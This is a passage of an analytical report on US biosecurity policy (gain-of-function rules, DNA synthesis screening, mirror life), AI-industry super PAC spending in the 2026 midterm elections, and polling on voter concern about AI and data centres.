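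The case for caution in pathogen research does not depend on where Covid-19 came from. Even if the virus had a natural origin, a laboratory could still release a worse one. But a voter who hears this case together with the claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory will probably accept or reject both.

### Trump's order of May 2025

In *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order signed on 5 May 2025, Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight and of funding research in China. He ended federal funding for dangerous research in China and other countries with weak oversight, suspended that funding in the United States, and gave officials deadlines for new rules.

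| Task | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the 2024 rules on screening DNA orders | 3 August 2025 | A policy for federal grantees, by late 2026 |
| Replace the 2024 rules on risky pathogen research | 2 September 2025 | New policy dated 20 July 2026 |
| Plan for research without federal money | 1 November 2025 | July 2026 policy left further action to a working group |

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which came more than ten months late, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines such research by seven outcomes, which include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or drugs, extending the range of species it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban covers work that seeks such an outcome, achieves it or has a substantial risk of doing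 so, if the consequences for society could be serious. Work that might fall under the ban can be funded only after a new independent board reviews it and makes a recommendation to the funding agency, which then decides. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal research funding for up to five years.

The new federal rules can cover any biological agent, whereas earlier rules applied mainly to listed pathogens (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). Officials planned to put the new rules into effect in mid-November 2026. The policy's threshold for serious harm is fairly low, and its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The policy mentions large-scale harm but not extinction, so it is at step 2 on the four-step scale.

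Scientists disagree about whether the ban will make Americans safer. The American Society for Microbiology argued that its broadly defined categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does allow the development of vaccines and other countermeasures. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, asked its critics for one example of dangerous gain-of-function work that had helped produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*). His challenge is fair for the most dangerous experiments, but researchers cannot always predict whether a change will make a virus more transmissible, and a university that could lose five years of funding may cancel useful work to be safe.

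### The Democratic position

Democrats have not generally defended unrestricted research. Biden's administration issued its own rules in 2024 and suspended funding for EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed American money to the Wuhan laboratory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the rules would have created a single review process for risky work on biological agents and toxins. They were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump ordered officials to replace them.

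The main difference is that the Democrats required review and Trump added a prohibition. Trump's order relies on a law Biden signed in December 2022 that restricts funding for pathogen research in hostile countries. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, placed the order in a "longstanding bipartisan tradition" but feared that it threatened crucial research.

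It is unclear whether a future Democratic president would keep the ban. The *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025*, which Tennessee Republican Tim Burchett introduced in June 2025, would give Trump's order the force of law (U.S. Congress, 2025). Without such a law, another president could withdraw the policy as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's.

### DNA screening

Synthetic DNA companies turn a sequence in a customer's file into a physical molecule. Screening an order means checking who the customer is and whether the sequence could help build a dangerous pathogen or toxin. This is one of the few chances to stop a plan while it exists only on a computer.

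American guidance on nucleic acid screening began in 2010 as voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's 2023 order on AI led the White House science office to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which it presented as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. Buying from companies that screened became a condition of federal research money. Trump repealed the AI order in January 2025 and in May ordered a revised framework within 90 days. The framework was tied to the AI order he had rejected, but he had not rejected screening itself.

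More than a year later, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the science office to ask whether the revision existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In July 2026 Congress's own research service could not determine whether it did (Legis1, 2026). *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) described a further delay that October. Companies would soon have to screen for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, as well as those that resemble known threats, but the promised guidance had not appeared. The broader screening matters because AI can help to design a harmful molecule that looks unlike anything on a list of known threats.

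Members of both parties in Congress support gene synthesis screening. Julia Brownley, a California Democrat, led a bipartisan proposal to tie research funding to screening. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, went further in January 2026 with a bill that would make the Commerce Department require screening by gene synthesis companies, described in National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes the latest executive policy but urges Congress to cover buyers who receive no federal money.

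Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the bipartisan support to national security, a run of biosecurity incidents, and companies that want the rules in law. Careful companies have reason to want this because careless rivals can otherwise offer cheaper and faster service. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, and of gridlock in Congress.

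### Pandemic preparedness

Pandemic preparedness has a less stable bipartisan record. Congress passed the main preparedness law in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019 with support from both parties, but let parts of it lapse in September 2023. In 2022 Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, wrote a law that created a White House office for pandemics. After returning to the presidency, Trump left that office largely unstaffed and took the United States out of the World Health Organization, which it had rejoined under Biden.

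On engineered pathogens, parties disagree mostly about international bodies, vaccines and the power of health officials, all of which became more divisive during Covid-19. Few politicians argue against preparing for a pandemic, but campaigning on the issue has not reliably won votes. Carrick Flynn, who campaigned on preventing pandemics, lost a Democratic primary in Oregon in 2022.

### Mirror life

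Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Scientists may eventually be able to build bacteria entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Few biological dangers that governments discuss come closer to being an existential risk.

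No party appears to have mentioned mirror life in an election programme, but a footnote to the Trump government's July 2026 policy counts "creation of mirror organisms" as making a biological agent more harmful. This makes the work ineligible for federal money but does not stop privately funded laboratories from doing it. The footnote does not mention extinction, and officials rather than Republican politicians may have added it.

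### Why some of these issues became partisan

Gain-of-function research became partisan after the COVID-19 pandemic, when Republicans blamed American officials. Before the pandemic, a Democratic administration had been more restrictive than a Republican one. Trident became partisan for different reasons. It is expensive, MPs have to vote on it, and it fits into older arguments about military strength, peace and Scottish independence. DNA screening costs little, no well-known person is blamed for it, and neither party has a reason to oppose the other over it.

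Low partisanship has not produced quick action. Screening has had support in both parties for years, but no general law requires it. By contrast, the partisan dispute over gain-of-function research, an issue that mattered to the president and his supporters, led to a ban with serious penalties. That ban is easier to reverse because Democrats had little part in writing it and Congress has not enacted it.

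These precedents are an uncertain guide to how parties will approach AI. Parliament can end Trident by refusing to fund it, and the US government can discourage most risky pathogen research by withdrawing grants. Private investors finance frontier AI, so a government that wanted to stop it would need a law or some control over the companies' chips and data centres. Stopping AI would also affect the millions of voters who use it at work, whereas few would notice if a virology experiment ended.

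Nuclear deterrence does not transfer well to AI either. Supporters of Trident assume that the prime minister controls the missiles. Politicians who want to beat China to superintelligence similarly assume that people would control it, but safety researchers doubt this. No party denies that a nuclear war could kill millions, whereas politicians still disagree about whether AI could escape human control.

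A party's caution about one technology is weak evidence of caution about another. In their July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research, Trump's officials wrote that some biological research should not take place "in any circumstance". Two months later, Trump told the United Nations that he would only encourage superintelligence. The July policy also permits purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a hostile country or institution. A government group will monitor how AI affects this work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

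## Campaign money and the 2026 US midterm elections

In 2022 Carrick Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon on a promise to prevent future pandemics. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and later convicted of fraud, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Both men belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has spent heavily on reducing the risk of human extinction. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, spent about $1 million more in support of Flynn. He lost the Democratic primary to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who won roughly twice as many votes.

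Observers offered several explanations for Flynn's loss. He had never held office and had spent much of his career away from Oregon. The outside money itself became an issue, and Latino Democrats resented House Majority PAC for opposing a Latina candidate. Many of the advertisements focused on Flynn's life story, with little about pandemics, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought about his main cause.

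In the 2026 midterm elections, investors and executives from the AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation. AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 House and Senate races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of their advertisements did not discuss AI, and many of the candidates they helped were likely to win anyway.

### Groups modelled on the crypto industry's super PAC

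The largest group copied Fairshake, a super PAC through which the crypto industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method, in which an industry builds a very large fund, punishes candidates who want rules it dislikes, and helps allies or possible allies in both parties. Other politicians see the punishment and may decide that the subject is not worth the trouble, so one conspicuous defeat can influence many more of them than the fund could afford to oppose.

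Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out a problem with using this method for AI. Few Americans owned crypto, whereas public anger about AI was already growing in both parties. A candidate could therefore use the AI industry's attacks to win votes.

The Leading the Future network began in August 2025 and shares a strategist with Fairshake. Its lead committee passes donations to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. In October 2026 another arm, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network through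 federal filings.

Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a single set of light national rules that would override stricter state laws. It says it opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

Its main rival, Public First, wants more transparency from frontier AI companies and limits on exports of advanced chips. It opposes overriding state laws unless Congress provides adequate federal safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group, which has an arm for each party. Its non-profit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave another $1 million.

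Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using the company's money on elections. The grant may still help with campaigning, because using it for other work frees more of the non-profit's remaining donations for elections. Anthropic would have to obey the rules that Public First promotes, but Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics suspect those rules would also benefit its business.

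Two Democratic operatives founded a third group, Guardrails Alliance, in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future and support stronger AI rules. Its donors include current and former OpenAI employees, so the company's president and some of its staff funded opposing campaigns. None of the three groups' stated aims goes as far as the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed.

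### What they spent

| Group | Direct spending on federal races | Total in other reports | Candidates supported | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | About $24 million by late October | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Guardrails Alliance | About $1.6 million | – | 2 | 1 |

The larger totals and the two big networks' candidate counts come from a syndicated report on NDTV Profit, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The smaller totals cover independent expenditures, which are payments a super PAC reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for supporting or opposing a particular candidate.

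Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan. Together these almost exactly match the $37.3 million in the filings. The rest of the $54 million probably went on overheads and state races, such as Florida's election for governor, where the network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, a Republican. Overheads can be large, as Transformer's *Think Big* shows: the Democratic arm had spent $23.1 million in total by mid-October, but only $18.8 million in independent expenditures by 1 December.

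The gap for Public First is wider and harder to explain. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks, which leaves about $23 million for Public First after subtracting Leading the Future's share. By 26 October, Public First had spent another $1.1 million on the general election, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarised Sledge's figures. The group's own figure of $63 million may include the non-profit's issue advertising, spending on state politics, and transfers to other committees. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because a non-profit reports much less to the FEC than a super PAC does.

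The Campaign Legal Center alleges in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* that American Mission and Think Big each reported paying nearly all their money to a single company founded shortly after the super PAC. If the complaint is right, their filings show which candidate a payment helped but not what it bought.

Leading the Future also announced that it had $140 million, but that figure counted commitments, and its lead committee has reported raising $75.1 million. Brockman withdrew a promised $25 million donation in September after OpenAI employees protested. Even $140 million is less than the $166 million that Fairshake spent on the midterms or the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent.

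### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First won 59 percent. Most seats in Congress are safe for one party, so a group that supported only the favourites in those seats could win nearly every race without changing any results. The higher win rate therefore does not show that Leading the Future spent its money better.

Leading the Future often supported favourites. In March, the three candidates it backed in Republican primaries all won, each in a Republican seat, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It later supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both leading Senate candidates with Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026).

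Supporting a likely winner can still make sense, because the donor gains the goodwill of a member of Congress at little risk. In a safe seat, the primary is also usually the only contest money could affect. But the candidate's win is not evidence that voters shared the donor's view of AI.

A group's record also depends on when its wins are counted. In Montana, American Mission spent $877,000 on the Republican primary, and its candidate, Aaron Flint, won by 30 points. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) takes its title from a remark by his opponent, Al Olszewski. Flint then lost to a Democrat in November, so he counts as a win in a tally of primaries but not in a tally of new members.

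Support for a candidate may also have little to do with AI. Public First spent more than $950,000 on Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in her primary against Phil Lyman. Both candidates had similar concerns about a proposed data centre in the state. The group said Maloy had worked on AI regulation, but Lyman suspected it was helping her because its co-founder, Stewart, previously held her seat.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

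The most expensive fight between the networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state legislator and former data scientist, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law. Leading the Future chose him as its first target.

It spent $8.2 million against him. Three AI-focused super PACs spent nearly $19 million for him, including about $13 million from Public First. (Stan puts Public First's spending at $15 million, perhaps because the group counts more than its independent expenditures.) Another supporter, Dream NYC, relied most heavily on two AI safety employees, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. HR NEWS reports that a super PAC with money from former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Micah Lasher, one of Bores's rivals. That makes about $37 million of outside spending on one primary.

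*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that the first attack advertisement criticised Bores for wanting to regulate AI at state level. Later ones presented him as untrustworthy. They pointed out that Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022, when he first ran for the state legislature, and asked whether Bores should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". The AI industry was using a connection with the donor who had backed Flynn against another candidate, four years after Flynn's defeat. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Weigel that Bores was acting for the effective altruism movement.

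Public First's advertisement described Bores as a computer engineer who "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be". It credited him with writing a law to put safeguards on AI and hold large technology companies accountable.

With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent and Bores 35 percent. Leading the Future had achieved its aim of defeating Bores, who wrote a law the industry disliked, but it is unclear how much the group's money affected the result. Lasher had the support of the governor, Bloomberg and Jerry Nadler, the district's retiring congressman. He also campaigned on AI safety and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centres, according to Encode AI. He may therefore be no easier for the industry to deal with.

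Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, argued that the attack had helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had an interest in saying so, but Weigel had also written early in the campaign that Bores was far behind the leaders. But Bores's allies were spending more than twice as much as his attackers, so his rise may have come from the attack's publicity, from $19 million of favourable advertising, or from his own campaigning.

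### Wiener, Rutinel and the South Carolina Senate race

Public First did help to elect two candidates who had written other state AI laws. One was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The group gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, and he won a House seat in San Francisco. The city is so heavily Democratic that his main competition came from the left, so his victory shows that writing the law did him no serious harm there, but not how he would have done in a swing district.

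Manny Rutinel's race in Colorado was a harder test. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that he won one of the most closely divided districts in the country after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. His win suggests that a candidate can campaign successfully on regulating AI. But Colorado's AI law mainly addresses discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, so his win does not show whether warnings of extinction would have worked as well.

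Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. The network supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, and increased its spending as her seat began to look vulnerable. Reported totals are $4.1 million, $4.8 million and $5.2 million. The highest is from the latest copy of the filings and includes spending by both American Mission and Building the Future.

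Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for phone-free schools and better protection of children online. Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote. Carson said that her defeat showed "being pro-data center can't help you". He has an interest in that conclusion because he leads the rival network, and data centres alone do not explain why a Republican lost a Senate race in South Carolina.

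### What the advertisements said about AI

Researchers at the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group that had collected more than 175 of the advertisements by August, told Jenkins that most did not present AI as a campaign issue. Both networks ran such advertisements. The one for Maloy quoted Trump's praise of her, and one for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, said she stood up to drug companies.

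One Texas advertisement called the lawyer Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China". Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) notes that names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC also gave viewers no hint of a link to AI.

This was sensible campaigning, since the purpose was to elect a friendly candidate and most voters cared more about other issues. It also makes the sums spent a poor measure of how much voters heard about AI. A viewer in Oregon or Texas could have seen many ads funded by an AI company's rivals and allies without learning that AI regulation was at stake.

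Bores's race was the main exception, but even there the lines reporters quoted were about trust, children and the power of large companies. Public First warned of danger but did not mention extinction or loss of control, perhaps because its advertisers thought a broader warning would persuade more people.

### Why both networks largely left the general election

By Sledge's count in late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public First had spent nothing on the general election until a few days earlier. Leading the Future had more to spend, with $34 million still available across its network at that point, and it finished with just over $20 million.

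Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and a technology that might take their jobs and "maybe kill us all". If industry support could be used against a candidate, as it was in South Carolina, a careful donor would avoid close races. The networks had also lost backers. Brockman had withdrawn, and the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

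Leading the Future gave a less embarrassing reason, according to UA.News, which was that it considered primaries the better place to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI policy. This is plausible, because a primary has fewer voters and no party label to guide them. A group that wants allies in both parties also has reason to stay out of races that decide which party controls Congress. But the network spent on Graham when she was in trouble, so it was not following a strict rule.

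Both explanations are probably partly right. A plan to concentrate on primaries accounts for the large early spending, while AI's unpopularity helps explain why the network left so much unspent. Fear of voters is a weaker explanation for Public First's absence, since its demand for stronger rules was popular.

Guardrails Alliance, by contrast, saved most of its money for the autumn. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group planned to spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Two of the three, Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost.

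### The national swing to the Democrats

Democrats won in places that had seemed out of reach, including Texas, and this swing explains many of the AI groups' results. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, even though those backed by Public First had promised some support for AI rules. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom Leading the Future had spent more than $300,000 supporting in the primaries, won a hotly contested seat. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result better than which network had backed them.

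Fox News had described Flint's Montana district as reliably Republican. His defeat, like Graham's, would be surprising in an ordinary year but fits a national swing of this size.

Gomez is an exception because his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist who challenged him from the left, so a swing from Republicans to Democrats could not have beaten him. Guardrails Alliance spent money opposing him and $300,000 supporting her. His connection with the AI industry may have hurt him, but voters in his district might have wanted a more left-wing member anyway.

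The swing and the anger about AI may be partly related. Some Democrats campaigned against data centres, which voters rejected in nearly all the local ballot measures on election day. To estimate the AI money's effect, researchers would have to compare Republicans who received it with Republicans in similar seats who did not. No such comparison appears to have been published by early December 2026.

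### Whether the money silenced candidates

Bores said in his concession speech that his opponents had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them", according to WYSU (2026). If so, they had little visible success. Bores talked about AI more after the attack, Lasher won while promising safety rules, and Wiener and Rutinel are going to Congress. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff accused technology executives in his victory speech of building bunkers while warning that AI "risks human extinction". Donors from the AI industry had given his campaign $112,750, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*.

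Candidates also did not always adopt the positions of the groups that backed them. Both networks advertised for Donalds in Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with $1.1 million, called for federal guardrails after the election and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

These examples cannot settle the matter, because a candidate who drops the subject out of fear leaves no record of it. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, thinks Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Intimidation would work best on legislators who had not yet said anything about AI, who are also the hardest to count.

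Leading the Future is protected mainly by the difficulty of passing laws, so it may not need to silence anyone. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network has allies in both parties, and a few of them could weaken or delay a bill without defending the industry in public.

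## What polls and experiments show about voters

In October 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and in November local voters restricted data centres almost everywhere the question was on the ballot. But fewer than one in a hundred voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. These results are compatible because people can worry about AI without wanting a particular law, and can support a law without choosing a candidate because of it. Few of the polls included a question about extinction.

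### Whether people worry

In an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Chapman University survey the same month found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism, climate change or running short of money (Marketplace 2026, *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*).

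Fewer people worry about losing their own jobs to technology than about what AI will do to the economy. Half of the respondents to a Pew survey were seriously concerned about AI's economic effect, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. In a Gallup poll, 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

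A Politico survey of more than 2,000 American adults in September came closer than these figures to measuring fear of extinction. Respondents were asked to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Sixty-two percent said they would stop and hope that other laboratories did the same, while 38 percent said they would carry on. Fifty-five percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats said they would stop.

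Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI*, concluded from this survey that most people would end the whole AI build-out if they could, and that a candidate who opposed AI would easily beat one who supported it. The survey supports neither claim. Respondents had to assume that the signs of danger existed, so their answers don't show how many believe in the danger, and the question didn't mention candidates. The survey is better evidence of how the parties' supporters differ, and the gap on this question was only 11 points. The 38 percent may include people who thought that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

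The poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023 asked whether people believed AI threatened humanity's future. Politico's poll asked about conduct in an imagined emergency, so comparing the two cannot show whether fear of extinction has grown.

### Whether people want rules

Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a law, or may only want companies to be more careful. Polls about specific restrictions are more informative, but many of them concern data centres. In October, Ohio Northern University found that 57 percent of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and limits on the electricity that very large data centres could use, and 55 percent opposed building data centres in their own communities, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

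Limits on data centres are a poor stand-in for rules on frontier AI. A resident who wants a smaller building or a lower electricity bill may not care which AI models are trained inside. Local limits also do little to slow the technology. More than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* (2026).

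The sponsor of a poll can also influence which rules it asks about. A manufacturing lobby published Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), an online survey of 1,800 registered voters. Seventy-three percent thought data centre projects should maximise job growth by using American-made materials. The sample was large and the answers may be sincere, but the question reflects what American manufacturers want to sell. A safety group might ask the same voters about testing powerful models and also find a large majority in favour, but neither result would show which policy voters cared about more.

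### The NBC exit poll

NBC found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56 percent of voters, a figure many news reports quoted after the midterm elections. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 percent called them a crucial factor and 33 percent a major one. According to MeriTalk, the combined share was 65 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans.

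The question combined two subjects. A voter worried about an electricity bill, one who had lost work to a chatbot and one who feared human extinction could all have given the same answer. The total could have been 56 percent even if none of them had thought about extinction. The figure also doesn't show whether respondents were for or against, since a builder who hoped for work on a data centre could have called the subject crucial too. News reports sometimes hid the problem by leaving out half of the question. Nazzaro and Frazin, for example, presented the result as a finding about data centres.

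Pollsters could separate the two topics by asking a random half of the sample about AI and the other half about data centres. They could then split the AI question into separate questions on jobs, child safety, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The 26-point party gap is also hard to interpret. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues. Democrats were out of power and angry with the president, so some of the gap probably reflects how strongly they felt about the election in general.

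Results from individual states also cast doubt on whether campaigning on data centres makes the subject much more important to voters. The Democrat Sherrod Brown had built much of his Senate campaign in Ohio around data centres. The share of respondents who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor was 55 percent in Ohio, 57 percent in Texas and 53 percent in Mississippi, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is sceptical of AI regulation. If Brown's campaign had had a large effect, Ohio's share should be clearly higher than the other two, but it falls between them.

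The same exit poll included a question on whether AI would do more harm than good to society. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters expected more harm. The Cato Institute gives lower figures for three states: 58 percent in Ohio, 56 percent in Texas and 55 percent in Mississippi. All three lean Republican, so the national figure could be somewhat higher, but two-thirds looks doubtful and "more than half" is a safer estimate.

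### How AI ranks against other issues

In CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many named the cost of living. Voters could name any number of factors, so the 56 percent figure for AI does not show that AI displaced other concerns. In *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), CBS described data centres as a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue". American television networks often share exit-poll interviews, so the CBS and NBC results may not be independent.

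AI's apparent importance falls as the question forces people to choose.

| Poll in 2026 | What respondents had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Say how much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| Gallup, October | Rate the importance of 11 issues | 10th of 11 |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Name the most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% |
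| Gallup, May and July | Name the country's most important problem in their own words | Under 0.5% for computers and technology |

Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters by telephone for the October ranking. Half called the economy extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of healthcare. About 40 percent said it of immigration and 29 percent of climate change, which came last, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. AI and data centres ranked tenth, just above climate change, so a fairly large group, between 29 and about 40 percent of voters, must have called them extremely important.

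The last row of the table comes from Gallup (2026), which asked 1,001 adults in May to name a problem without giving them a list. Twenty-six percent named the government or poor leadership, and 15 percent named inflation. "Advancement of computers/technology" rounded to zero in both May and July. It had reached 1 percent in the two most recent readings in Gallup's running table. An open question is a very demanding test, since even government ethics, which came second in a similar one from Pew, got only 9 percent. Gallup's categories may also hide some concern about AI, because a respondent who said that machines were taking people's jobs might have been counted under unemployment.

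The same question gives a rough idea of how often Americans think of the other dangerous technologies. In May, 4 percent named war or the fear of war, a separate 5 percent named the conflict in the Middle East, and less than half a percent named diseases and viruses. The categories do not separate nuclear war from other wars, or engineered pathogens from ordinary illness.

Other polls placed AI higher. UA.News reported that Emerson College's September poll listed AI regulation immediately after immigration and petrol prices. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). An issue's rank depends on what else is on the list, so dividing the economy into petrol, rent and groceries will push other issues down.

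Congressional staff expected AI to matter little to voters. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026), an April survey, found that 6 percent of senior congressional staff put AI and data centres among voters' top three issues for the midterms. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed, at 7 and 5 percent, and 93 percent of staff overall chose inflation and the cost of living. The staff were roughly right about what mattered most to voters, but they could easily have missed how many people would be angry about data centres without ranking them first.

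Economic and political worries also dominated elsewhere. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) describes a survey conducted between March and October 2025, in which Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their nation's top problem. In Ireland, 57 percent named economic problems or affordability. Young adults in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand were nearly as worried about these as young adults in Ireland, while about a third of Americans named politics and government. The interviews predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, so they cannot show how people responded to those events.

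### Counting the data-centre votes

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other reports gave different totals, but this is the best figure because it includes every result.

| Reported count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 40 of 41 for limits | Local measures on 3 November, all counted |
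| 33 passed and 6 leading, of 45 | One website's tally the next morning, with five results missing |
| All 33 limits passing, 11 of 13 permissions failing | A second website's early tally |
| 44 restrictions approved | Rosebud Consulting's count for November |
| 43 cities | Places that voted to restrict data centres, not separate measures |
| 46 of 47 for limits | Measures decided during 2026, up to 4 November |

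The last row is a count by the election website Ballotpedia, reported in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026). It is higher partly because it includes votes held earlier in the year. The election-day totals probably differ because the compilers defined a data-centre measure differently. For example, the list in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) includes votes to recall officials who had supported data centres, which a count of limits on construction would leave out.

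The data centre industry won one small victory, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, voters there rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects, but they did not vote for a particular data centre.

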